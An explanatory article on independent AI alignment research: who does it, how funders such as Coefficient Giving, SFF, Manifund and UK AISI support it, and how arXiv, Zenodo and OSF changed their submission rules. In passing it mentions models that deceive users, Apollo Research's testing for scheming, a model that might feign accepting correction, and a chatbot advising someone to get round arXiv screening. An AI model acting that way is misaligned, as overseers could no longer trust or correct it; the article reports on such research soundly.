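# Independent AI alignment research outside the large labs: funding, open repositories and claims of priority

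## Who does alignment research outside the large labs, and how a paper becomes public

Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. A researcher might train a language model to admit its mistakes, trace the computations inside a network that lead to a false answer, or work out in theory when an artificial agent would allow people to switch it off. Surveys and headcounts mostly use the wider label "AI safety". Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the field, uses that label for technical work meant to keep future AI systems from doing large unintended harm.

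Much alignment research happens inside the large labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others. Their researchers have salaries, computing power and a well-known employer. Other alignment researchers work outside these labs, some without a university affiliation either. They have to find their own ways to share results with colleagues, and they rely on forums, public file archives and dated records of who had which idea when.

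### Who the researchers are

In the broad sense, an independent researcher is anyone who does alignment research without being employed by a large lab. Their circumstances vary widely. Staff at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, or METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, draw a salary and have colleagues who can read their drafts. Academics have much the same, plus students and a library. Staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute and at start-ups such as Goodfire are also salaried and reasonably well placed to publish papers.

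Fellows are less settled. A programme such as MATS pairs newcomers for a few months with an experienced mentor, who may well work at a large lab. Fellows have an institution to list under their name during those months, but may not have one afterwards. Other individuals live on a grant from a foundation or fund, and some do the research in the evenings without pay or affiliation. These last two groups are independent in the narrow sense that they belong to no lab, university or institute. People move between all of these positions, sometimes within a year, so a paper's title page shows only its author's affiliation at the time.

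### How many there are

No one has a good count of unaffiliated alignment researchers. The newest headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), puts technical AI safety at 604 full-time equivalents in 67 active organisations, up from about 300 people in the same author's 2022 estimate. The author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published output, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess.

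On a tally of the table's rows, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta account for 90 of the 604, university groups for about 130 and the AI Security Institute for 50. That would put about 85% of the field outside the large labs, which is probably too high. Commenters found the lab figures surprisingly small, and one said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, against 30 in the table. The author replied that the count included only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), and so could miss lab employees who do such work part-time. The share also depends on what counts as safety work. Arb Research put the number of people who adjust model behaviour after the main training run, mostly at the labs, at more than 500 "in some sense". Adding 500 to the total would lower the outsiders' share to roughly half.

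The count has a worse problem for anyone interested in unaffiliated researchers: it counts organisations, so it leaves out people working alone and supporting themselves with savings. Five rows contain a single person, but three of those are named organisations.

The 2022 post *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* comes closest to counting independent alignment researchers. It first used contributors to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, as a stand-in for independents. A reader objected that several of the top contributors worked at known organisations and had therefore been counted twice. The author then looked up everyone who had posted on the forum over about six months and put about 80 people, of the roughly 300 in technical work, in a group called "Other". That group includes academics and fellows as well as independents, so 80 overstates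 the number of unaffiliated people on the forum. It also leaves out anyone who published elsewhere. Nobody seems to have repeated the count.

Catalogues of papers have the same gap. In 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel built the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* ("TAI" is transformative AI), collecting papers largely by asking safety organisations what they had produced. When a reader complained that this favoured the organisations, the reply was that Riedel and Deibel had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers and that this was "not fair".

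Safety research is a small share of AI research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project on AI research, found about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. These made up only about 2% of all AI research, even under a deliberately broad definition of safety.

### From forum posts to arXiv, with the forums still there

In the 2000s and early 2010s, the field consisted of a few institutes and the people who argued with them online. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford published reports under their own names. Much of the discussion was on LessWrong, a community site about reasoning and AI. The Agent Foundations Forum, a more technical site, opened around 2015. Its successor, the Alignment Forum, appeared in a trial version in July 2018 and launched on 29 October that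 year, according to the EA Forum's history (2020).

Meanwhile, machine learning had begun to produce systems on which people could run alignment experiments. Experiments suit the format of a conference paper, so more of the work went to arXiv, the free online archive where most machine-learning papers first appear. Kirchner and colleagues collected forum posts and papers for *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) and found that yearly output had grown from under 20 items in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. Theoretical work tended to go to the Alignment Forum and applied work to arXiv.

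Authors kept posting on the forums, and forum posts grew faster than arXiv papers over those years. In a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, which *Unintentional AI safety research* cites, about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* shows a drop in formal technical papers from safety organisations, from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, while the web items in the database rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel, who compiled the database, warn against reading much into this, since they gathered blog posts haphazardly and may have missed many recent papers.

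Researchers still use both arXiv and the Alignment Forum. For its 2025 review, Arb Research searched arXiv for every paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and went through all of the year's Alignment Forum posts. It left out private documents and chat servers, which contain an unknown amount of further work.

The field also lacks a central venue. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. For ethics, it uses the complete proceedings of two conferences, 1,775 papers. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the paper starts from an earlier collection of reviewed papers and adds papers and preprints from 35 labs and individual researchers identified in earlier surveys, for a total of 1,780. This method is reasonable, but it would include an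 unaffiliated author's unreviewed preprint only if an earlier survey had already identified the author.

### One paper's route

Suppose a database administrator with no university post or grant has spent her evenings testing whether a small, freely downloadable language model changes its written reasoning when she tells it in the prompt that someone is reading along. She has a fifteen-page paper, some code and a table of results.

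Before the experiment, she could have filed her plan with a registry, a service that stores study plans publicly with a fixed date. Filing a plan before collecting or examining the data is called preregistration. Registries generally do not ask anyone to judge whether the plan is good. The plan becomes useful later, when readers can compare it with the finished paper.

**A forum post** is the quickest way to get readers. On LessWrong, a moderator reviews a newcomer's first submission and may reject it, and the author then receives one or more of the stock explanations listed in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. The moderator checks whether the post meets the site's standards but does not rerun the experiment. Once the post is up, anyone may comment. It may get expert comments within hours or no comments at all.

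The Alignment Forum is harder to enter. According to a version of its *Welcome and FAQ* from around August 2021, 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. These members were researchers at established organisations and their collaborators, and everyone else was advised to start on LessWrong. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student in interpretability complains of applying twice in 2020 and hearing nothing. A co-author who was already a member then contacted a moderator, who suggested posting to LessWrong for promotion to the Forum. The two declined and decided to use the co-author's account instead. This is a single, old case, but the administrator in the example has no co-author who is a member.

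A paper can become public through a repository, a service that stores research files publicly under a stable address. Zenodo, which CERN runs, accepts files from any discipline. The administrator fills in a title, her name, a description and a licence, then uploads her paper and code and publishes them. Nobody reads the paper before it goes public. The record receives a DOI, a permanent identifier that keeps working if the web address changes. A DOI certifies nothing about the contents, though people who have seen DOIs only on journal articles may take one as a mark of quality.

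Her paper is now a preprint, which is a paper made public before, or without, peer review. If she later deposits two more papers with their data and code, and links them all as parts of one programme, she has a preprint suite.

arXiv is also a repository, but it screens submissions. A newcomer may first need an endorsement from an established author to submit in a given field. Volunteer moderators then check that the paper is on topic and has the form of a research article, but not whether its result is right. They have refused alignment posts that the author had simply printed to PDF.

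The effort may be worth it because many readers and tools start from arXiv. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes one such tool. Its maker began with about 350 safety papers, gathered some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had a language model pick out and summarise around 3,000 that were clearly about safety. The maker acknowledges that blog posts and other work without an arXiv entry are underrepresented. A paper that cited fewer than three of the starting papers would also be left out, unless it was one of them.

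Large machine-learning conferences host workshops, which are small meetings on one topic with their own organisers. The organisers typically send each submission to two or three volunteers, who check that it fits the topic and look for obvious faults. A reviewer may have several other papers to read, but this is the first stage at which someone other than the author has agreed to read the whole paper and give an opinion on it. Many workshops publish no formal proceedings, so the author can submit the same work elsewhere.

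A paper submitted to a journal or a main conference goes through full peer review, in which specialists read it and advise an editor or conference chair on whether to publish. The editor rejects papers that are out of scope or clearly too weak. The reviewers ask whether the method supports the conclusion, whether someone has done the work before, and whether the comparisons are fair. They usually take the reported numbers on trust, and few rerun the code. The process takes months. Alignment has no dedicated conference, and an alignment journal is only getting started in 2026, so the reviewers may well be general machine-learning researchers who have never read the forum discussion that led to the paper.

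A researcher can use several of these routes, in any order. Many authors post to a forum and to arXiv in the same week and send the paper to a conference afterwards, so the same work can appear in several places in slightly different versions.

The last step is citation, which the researcher doesn't control. Another author must know of her paper, think it relevant and choose to refer to it in a later work.

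An independent researcher can easily deposit a paper on Zenodo and post about it on LessWrong in the same evening. That leaves open what the public record proves about what she had written and when, whether readers believe the result, and whether later authors cite it. The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The deposit can be good evidence that her file existed on a certain day even if no one ever opens it, and a researcher at a large lab can read the post, find it convincing, build on it and cite somebody else.

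## Who pays, and what "independent" means

A researcher who doesn't work at a large lab may still depend on one. The lab may fund part of her grant, or control the only model she could use to answer her research question. People use "independent" to mean four different things, and a researcher can be independent in one sense but not the others.

A researcher has independence of employer if no large lab pays her salary. Headcounts of the field use this broad sense. She has independence of funding if nobody with a stake in her results funds her work. She has editorial independence if nobody else can stop, delay or change what she publishes. She has independence of access if she can run her experiments without permission from the company whose model she studies.

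The database administrator who spends her evenings testing a small, freely downloadable model has all four kinds of independence but hardly any computing power. Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, estimated the cost of such work in a progress report on Manifund, a grant-making website, around the start of 2024. One training run for his method on GPT-2 small, an old and tiny language model, took about 12 hours at $3 an hour, and he might need a dozen runs, or roughly $400 in total. He called that a lower bound and thought his computing budget of $10,000 a year might be two to five times too low. An unpaid author can probably afford $400, but not the $50,000 a year at the top of that range. The administrator could also pay to question a commercial model through its public interface, but she would see only its answers, and the company could close her account.

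A nonprofit that tests a lab's models can raise its own money and still depend on the lab for access. Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, was unsure in 2023 whether to ask a lab for a desk and access to its models. According to Manifund's 2026 appeal for donations, a $7,200 grant paid for five weeks of his research. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million from funders such as Macroscopic and Longview, and which carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Eleos has its own staff and donors, but any outside group that wants to test a model before release needs the lab's agreement, and the lab can refuse the next time. The group therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab even if it never takes the lab's money. If the agreement also lets the lab review the report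 before publication, the group gives up some editorial independence.

Another case is a mathematician whose university salary comes partly from a grant fund that OpenAI helped finance. She doesn't work for OpenAI and may never work with its models. Whether she is financially independent of OpenAI depends on how the fund works.

### The main funders

The most current survey is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its totals, as of 1 November 2026, are the compiler's estimates, often best guesses from public information. The same dollar can appear in two rows when one funder gives through another.

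| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M in 232 grants | $1B |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M in 88 grants | $64M |
| Manifund | $6M to 144 projects | $8M |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M in 20 grants | $4M |

**Coefficient Giving**, formerly Open Philanthropy, mostly gives away Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's money. It finds most of its grantees through its own research, and its grants range from $12,000 to $160 million. Its annual total is a poor measure of how much reaches people doing alignment experiments, because it also covers policy work, training programmes and other catastrophic risks. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million for 2024. (Open Philanthropy is the main funder of Transformer,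 a news outlet.) Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, a much wider category.

In September 2026 Coefficient handed its programme of grants for individuals moving into the field to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. BlueDot's rapid grants are the easiest funding for a newcomer to apply for, because the application takes about 15 minutes and the average decision takes five days. By 1 November BlueDot had made 1,181 rapid grants, averaging about $3,000. A grant of that size would pay for the administrator's computing but not for a year off work.

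**The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)** began in 2019 with Jaan Tallinn's money, and Moskovitz joined as a second donor in 2026. In its grantmaking procedure, called the S-Process, evaluators each rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. In its main 2026 round, the fund recommended 115 grants totaling $63.13 million, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz.

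SFF also has about 40 "speculators", each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants between rounds. Over 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had already received one of these grants, so in practice an applicant first has to convince a speculator.

**The Long-Term Future Fund** was for years the obvious place for an unaffiliated person to apply. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017 totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. The fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, then only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of its managers explains that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy also took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism,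 the charity that housed the fund. The manager had begun to choose grants with the charity's constraints in mind.

This is an ordinary administrative problem, but it falls hardest on people without an institution, because they lack a university's finance office, legal registration and staff who can answer a funder's questions. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes the successor, which does accept individuals and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000. The successor started with about $1 million and had published no grants by 1 November 2026. Most of the old fund's remaining money is going through Lightcone Commons, a new pool of donors that also uses the S-Process and can pay individuals.

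**Manifund's regranting** gives each expert a budget to award on their own judgement. Applicants post public proposals, and a single regrantor can approve a grant without a committee. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in all. The latest cycle includes a $502 travel grant and $200,000 for a research group. Many entries include the regrantor's reasons, which is unusual among funders and helps readers understand what persuades regrantors.

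Three of these funders share a major donor. Coefficient accounts for over 70% of the 2025 giving in Manifund's full table, and its main donors are Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz also provided almost half the money for SFF's latest main round and is one of the donors to Lightcone Commons. An applicant whom Coefficient turns down can still get a fresh hearing at SFF, because different people evaluate the proposal. But if Moskovitz lost interest in alignment, all three would lose funding at the same time.

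Few funders publish how many applicants they reject. Two small funders that do are grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, and the Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for research on AI systems that accept correction. In 2026, grantmaking.ai spent $1 million on 33 of 581 applications, about 6%. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed proposals received no funding. The Corrigibility Research Fund funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

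### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The project funds alignment research anywhere in the world, and its backers include governments, foundations and companies. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of all applications and about 59% of those shortlisted. By the awards in early 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*, the winners came from eight countries.

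UK AISI's announcement doesn't say how many of the 60 are individuals without an institution. On paper there should be none, because UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) requires the lead applicant to have an employment contract with a host organisation for the length of the grant. This rules out most doctoral students as lead applicants. Yet the same document welcomes independent researchers and says the institute will "usually" pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money. An unaffiliated winner would therefore appear in the records under that organisation's name.

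UK AISI chose to describe Alignment Project grants to the nonprofit LawZero and to professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists more Stanford professors. These few examples don't show what share of the grants went to universities, but the terms clearly suit them. Grants start at £50,000 and are normally paid monthly in arrears, so the first salaries have to come from other funds. By August 2026 UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* had closed to applications. The institute thought a similar programme unlikely that year, though it expected to run "further academic grant programs".

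Public funding doesn't guarantee editorial independence either. UK AISI grantees own what they produce, but the institute decides on publication restrictions case by case, depending on the project and who funds it. It advises applicants to clarify any requirements before they share results. Because it describes its funding agreement as typically not negotiable, researchers who care about editorial independence should ask about restrictions before signing.

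### Two small grants from 2023

Manifund's 2026 appeal presents six successes from its regranting. One is a pair of grants from July 2023: $25,000 to Bloom and $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which was then a concept for a game.

Bloom had been working independently for six months. His Manifund profile describes him as one of two maintainers of TransformerLens, a popular open-source package for studying the internals of language models. He proposed to study small networks trained on records of moves in a simple grid game to find out how such a network represents a goal. He hoped the answer would help people detect misaligned goals in larger systems.

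After several failed attempts, Bloom and Jay Bailey published a forum post in October 2023 showing that they had located and altered one network's internal representation of the grid. Bloom and Matthew Watkins then showed in another post that the language model GPT-J stores information about a word's letters in a form that researchers can edit. When they deleted a letter, the model tended to predict a later letter from the same word. Neither post was popular on LessWrong. Bloom wrote in his progress report that he couldn't claim to have "moved the needle" much, partly because he had bet that language models would be harder to study than they turned out to be.

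By then a newer technique, the sparse autoencoder, had appeared. It is a second network that breaks the activity inside a language model into many separate features, a lot of which a person can recognise, such as "words starting with M". Bloom asked his two main funders whether he could switch to it, and they agreed. He wrote his own software for training sparse autoencoders and joined MATS, the mentoring programme, under Neel Nanda, who had received $70,000 from Open Philanthropy for independent interpretability research. Lightspeed Grants funded Bloom for six more months.

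According to Manifund, Bloom later released SAE Lens, a public library for this kind of work, and worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, another interpretability project. He now leads the model transparency team at UK AISI. Neuronpedia dropped the game and became open-source interpretability infrastructure that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Its later donors included the Long-Term Future Fund, SFF and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants.

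The story comes from the funder's appeal for more donations. Manifund chose its six cases from hundreds of grants, partly using a language model's ranking, and gives no comparable account of grants that led nowhere. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing, so a few good outcomes are compatible with many failures. It is also hard to say how much the $25,000 contributed, because Bloom had a second grant, an experienced supervisor and the luck of a new technique arriving halfway through, and he might have found other money.

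Still, his progress report from the time is good evidence of how a small grant works, because he wrote it before anyone knew the work would turn out well. The grant gave him six months to publish two minor results, notice that the field had moved, and change direction after talking to his funders and a few other researchers. An Alignment Project grantee, with a host organisation and payments tied to milestones, would have found it harder to change direction.

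### Does lab money compromise the work?

The argument that lab funding makes research less independent rests on the labs' stake in the results. A paper showing that a model deceives its users can embarrass the company that sells it or delay the next release. The argument is hard to dispute for research on a lab's own products, but much weaker for theorems in complexity theory, a field the Alignment Project also funds.

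People who live on grants have a reason not to offend their funders, particularly when the money runs out in a year. They can avoid giving offense without falsifying anything, by choosing the less awkward of two questions or leaving one experiment for later. This seems plausible for anyone who needs the income, though a tenured professor has less to fear than an individual on a six-month stipend.

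The argument also depends on the lab being able to influence who gets the money, or on the researcher expecting that it could. Finally, a paper doesn't list the experiments its author decided against, so readers can't see the damage and can only look at who paid. If all of this is true, readers should trust lab-funded work less when it serves as a check on labs.

The reply is that OpenAI can't use its grant to reward friends or punish critics if it doesn't choose who receives the money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the $7.5 million (the £5.6 million above) as funding for more of the projects that the Alignment Project had already vetted, and says that the grant neither creates a new selection process nor influences the existing one. Renaissance Philanthropy, a separate organisation, helps to administer the grant. At UK AISI, the staff who help applicants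 improve their proposals do not sit on the panel that assesses them.

That is a fairly strong defence against favouritism in this round, since expert reviewers had assessed a large pool of proposals before OpenAI announced its grant. But the assurance about influence comes from OpenAI itself. UK AISI's 2025 rules also allow "certain funders" to apply additional scoring methods to applications, so not every backer had to stay out of selection. The institute wrote those rules before OpenAI joined and doesn't say which funders it meant.

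Arm's-length administration also does little to limit a donor's influence on future funding rounds. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the £27 million, and administrators who want a similar contribution next time have a reason to avoid topics that would annoy the company. There is no evidence that UK AISI has done so, though an outsider would have trouble noticing if it had.

The intermediary may not last, either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large labs set up, started its AI Safety Fund in 2023 with the Meridian Institute as administrator. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. One of them, Apollo Research, tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers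 did not intend. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, so it has relied on labs or their industry body for both money and access. An independent administrator could have reduced only the financial dependence. None of this shows that Apollo has softened a finding.

Donors outside the labs also have preferences about what they fund, though critics of lab money sometimes write as if they didn't. Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 research areas in a funding call on technical safety, starred its favourites, marked with a dagger those for which it would set a high bar, and encouraged undecided applicants to choose a starred topic. This would have steered applicants who needed the money toward those topics, but the preference was public, so readers could allow for it.

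SFF went further in October 2026, when it withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth over public statements that it called contrary to its values. It did not cite any research result as a reason, and it had already paid out an earlier, smaller grant. The case shows that a grantee can lose a grant over public statements even when no lab is involved.

It is also getting harder to say what counts as lab money. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have been lab employees, and this year it is asking lab employees to contribute some of their own money. Their employers have no say in those grants, though the donors' wealth may depend on the company's share price. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. This rule is clear, but it will become expensive if, as Manifund expects, a lot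 of Anthropic and OpenAI money soon enters the field.

How much a reader should discount lab-funded research depends on its subject. Anyone with the training can check a proof, whoever paid for it. A report that a lab's newest model is safe deserves more caution if the lab financed the work and supplied the model, because outsiders may be unable to repeat the test.

### What funders look at

A funder deciding on a stranger's proposal has little evidence to judge it by. Manifund has about two full-time staff, and most regrantors, speculators and S-Process evaluators do the work alongside other jobs. They can't investigate every applicant, so they look for signs that someone can finish a piece of research.

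On its application form, UK AISI asks for research publications, preferably relevant ones, and recommends including links so that assessors can check them. Career changers may apply, but approval is "less likely" without evidence that they have successfully delivered work in the field. Applicants from a large lab or a good university can also point to a job title and a supervisor. Those with neither have to rely on their work, which in practice means a preprint, a forum post or code that other people use, as Bloom had with TransformerLens.

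Personal recommendations also matter, perhaps as much. Thomas Larsen, a Manifund regrantor, backed one project after asking several people he trusted about the team. Joel Becker said his view of another group was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". An outsider who knows none of these people can't get such a reference directly, but can publish a result for them to read and discuss.

Some funders pay only after the work is done. The Corrigibility Research Fund has awarded $75,000 in prizes for completed research. In *Exploring novel research directions in prosaic AI alignment*, Lawrence Chan planned three months of full-time research at his own expense, hoping for retroactive funding if it went well. This arrangement lets funders judge results rather than promises, but it suits only researchers who have savings.

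This gives unaffiliated authors a reason to publish early. A preprint or post, even one with a small result, gives assessors something to read when an application is due before a journal has accepted the paper. The drawback is that authors release work before anyone else has checked it, and sometimes before they have finished it.

Polished text is also becoming weaker evidence of ability, since a language model can produce it in minutes. Coefficient automatically filters out submissions to its 2026 call for founders of new safety organisations if they appear AI-generated. Working code, or a series of dated posts that includes failed attempts, is harder to fake.

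## Depositing a paper: who is admitted and what the record keeps

Moderators at preprint archives, like funders, can no longer learn much about a stranger's work from polished prose. arXiv tightened its rules three times between October 2025 and May 2026. Among other archives, one closed to new papers, another paused submissions about AI, and a third began turning away about half of what it received. Most of the rules facing an unaffiliated author with an alignment paper are about a year old or newer.

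### Getting a paper onto arXiv

arXiv requires an endorsement before an author's first submission in a subject area. The database administrator with the paper on written reasoning would start a submission under artificial intelligence, and arXiv would send her a request to pass on to an endorser. A link under each abstract on the site shows which of that paper's authors may endorse, so her best approach is to go through the papers she cites and write to somebody whose work is close to hers. arXiv suggests sending the draft along. It also tells authors not to write to large numbers of people, or again and again to the same person. One favourable answer is enough for the area.

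Anyone who submitted enough arXiv papers in the area between three months and five years ago can endorse. arXiv sets the number for each field so that most scientists who have been active for a few years should qualify. In *Public ML Community Post*, an author seeking an endorser for a paper on alignment in automated financial decisions gave the computer science threshold as three papers. Forum posts don't count, so a researcher who has written for the Alignment Forum for years but never used arXiv can't endorse anybody, even if she is the best person to judge whether an alignment paper makes sense.

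The endorser should either know the author or see the paper, and should make sure that the paper suits the subject area. arXiv doesn't expect her to read it closely or confirm the result. She should refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field or if the work has no connection to current research. If she enters a refusal on the form, arXiv records it as a negative vote and doesn't tell the author. arXiv can still reject an endorsed paper or move it to another category.

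Some endorsers ask for more than arXiv does. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist who gets many requests from strangers, has published a three-step protocol. The author must have a LinkedIn profile with verified identity and send the complete draft, which Monperrus skims and then runs through an automated AI review. He says he wants to help genuine researchers who lack an endorser, and because the protocol is public, they can see in advance what he will ask for. But arXiv asks endorsers to keep drafts confidential, so an author who worries that someone else will use her idea might ask which AI service will process the file, or put the paper on Zenodo before she contacts anyone.

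Until January 2026, many newcomers to arXiv didn't need to find an endorser because they had an email address at a university or research institute. According to Library Learning Space (2026), which summarises a report in *Science*, arXiv ended this exemption on 21 January. First-time authors now need an endorsement from an established author in their field, unless they have already posted in the same section. An institutional address still helps when combined with earlier work. *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's page for mathematicians, lists two conditions for automatic endorsement: an institutional address and a claimed paper that a co-author submitted.

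Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, had explained the trouble with email addresses a few months earlier in an interview with Singh (2025). Ginsparg's son had asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it gave him a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv. When he asked whether his lack of expertise would be a problem, it advised him to register with an institutional email. Such addresses were never good evidence of expertise, since alumni and hospital staff can have them too. Singh called for a discussion of sending all first submissions through people who could vouch for the reasoning. arXiv's January rule partly does this, but endorsers don't have to vouch for the reasoning.

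The January rule made little formal difference to unaffiliated authors, who already needed an endorser because they had no institutional address. The newcomers who lost an easy route are mostly at universities, where a doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor. The indirect effect is probably worse for outsiders, because endorsers now get requests from both groups, and an email from an unknown person with no institution is the easiest to ignore.

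### Papers that argue rather than report

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would no longer consider review articles (surveys of what others have found) or position papers (arguments for a view) unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The Decoder reports that arXiv had received a "flood" of both, many written with AI, and that many of the reviews were little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv maintains that this isn't a new rule, because it never officially accepted either type and moderators let them in only at their discretion. It may extend the practice to other fields if they have the same problem.

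The rule matters for alignment because much of the field's conceptual work is argument. Suppose a researcher writes that training a model to accept correction will fail, because a capable model would have reason to pretend to accept it. If she proves a theorem about a formal model of such an agent, or runs an experiment, she has an ordinary research paper and the rule doesn't apply. If she makes the case in prose, a moderator could reasonably call it a position paper, and it must pass peer review before arXiv will consider it. That reverses the usual order, in which authors post first and go through review afterwards.

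Alignment researchers will have more trouble getting prior acceptance than people in most fields. Their own conferences are small and recent, so many researchers will depend on general machine-learning reviewers. Workshops are easier to get into, but the announcement says workshop review generally falls short of traditional peer review and isn't enough. The rule also gives people who write conceptual papers a reason to add a small experiment or a few equations to make the papers look like research. Sometimes the addition will improve the argument, but in other cases the conclusion won't depend on it, and readers will have to work that out.

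The new arXiv rule is also a loss for newcomers. A careful survey of a narrow topic takes time and judgement but no computing budget, which makes it a practical first project for someone working alone. Newcomers can still publish such a survey on a forum or on Zenodo. Stanford's library advertises the Stanford Digital Repository as a place where Stanford authors can immediately get a DOI for papers the rule affects.

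### A one-year ban for unchecked AI text

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that authors who submit a language model's output without checking it will lose access to arXiv for a year. 404 Media quotes his examples of "incontrovertible evidence" that an author didn't check, which include references to papers that don't exist and leftover remarks by the model, such as an offer to revise the summary it has just written. The rule doesn't penalise authors who use a language model to tidy their English, provided they read the result and look up every reference.

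arXiv's representatives have described what happens after the year in slightly different ways. Dietterich wrote that a peer-reviewed venue must accept any later paper before the author submits it to arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this applies "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and that the restriction typically ends after three such papers. The milder version is still a heavy penalty for someone who does research in the evenings, as three accepted papers may take her several years. It is also a risk for anyone who writes with others, because arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible for the whole text if they agreed to be listed.

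arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can report those that slip through. Whether it can punish many offenders is doubtful. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, raised the problem in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). He cited a study by Zhao and others, Ginsparg among them, that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. On its estimates, thousands of arXiv manuscripts a year would qualify for a ban. Staff would have to decide each case and answer the appeals. If they pursue only a few, Richardson argued, careless authors have little reason to change. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin was more favourable, because she thinks the ban is aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that produce papers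 for sale.

An honest independent author can protect herself cheaply by opening every reference before she submits.

### Where else a newcomer can deposit

Zenodo is the easiest alternative. Its operators want to serve researchers who have no repository of their own, and they accept work from anyone, except for military purposes. According to *How does Zenodo deal with spam?*, an automated system approves, moderates or blocks users, based partly on human moderators' past labels. The moderators aren't subject experts and can't judge scientific quality. Zenodo leaves that to "communities", which are collections that specialists curate within the site.

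*What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* lists what the moderators remove, including abstracts without a paper, advertising, and machine-generated text too poor to be called research. The moderators are deliberately slow to remove speculative or disputed ideas, because these can be part of a scientific debate. This suits a field in which many papers concern systems that nobody has built yet. It also means that careful and confused arguments about such systems can both appear on Zenodo with the same kind of identifier.

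A paper admitted to Zenodo may still be hard to find. If a user isn't on its list of trusted accounts, Zenodo may keep search engines from indexing the user's records or rank them lower in its own search results. A new author could receive a DOI and then discover that a search for her exact title returns nothing. She can still send people the link, but strangers are unlikely to come across the paper.

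Another archive for papers from any discipline, the Open Science Framework (OSF) preprint server, has closed to new work. The nonprofit Center for Open Science, which runs OSF, suspended submissions in August 2025 and made the suspension indefinite that October. The center explained in *Update on the Future of OSF Preprints* (2025) that servers for single disciplines had better moderation and clearer limits, and that a general server without expert oversight had trouble with AI-generated papers and paper mills. Papers already on the server remain available, and their authors can upload new versions. OSF still hosts 14 servers run by research communities, including PsyArXiv for psychology and SocArXiv for social science.

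In November 2025 SocArXiv announced a 90-day pause on papers about AI, including tests of AI models and theories about AI's future. This covers most alignment research. The organisers said openly that they wanted to be able to reject such papers more quickly. They made exceptions for peer-reviewed papers and, case by case, for empirical social science on the effects of AI. SocArXiv had already limited itself to social science and begun to require an ORCID account, a free personal identifier for researchers.

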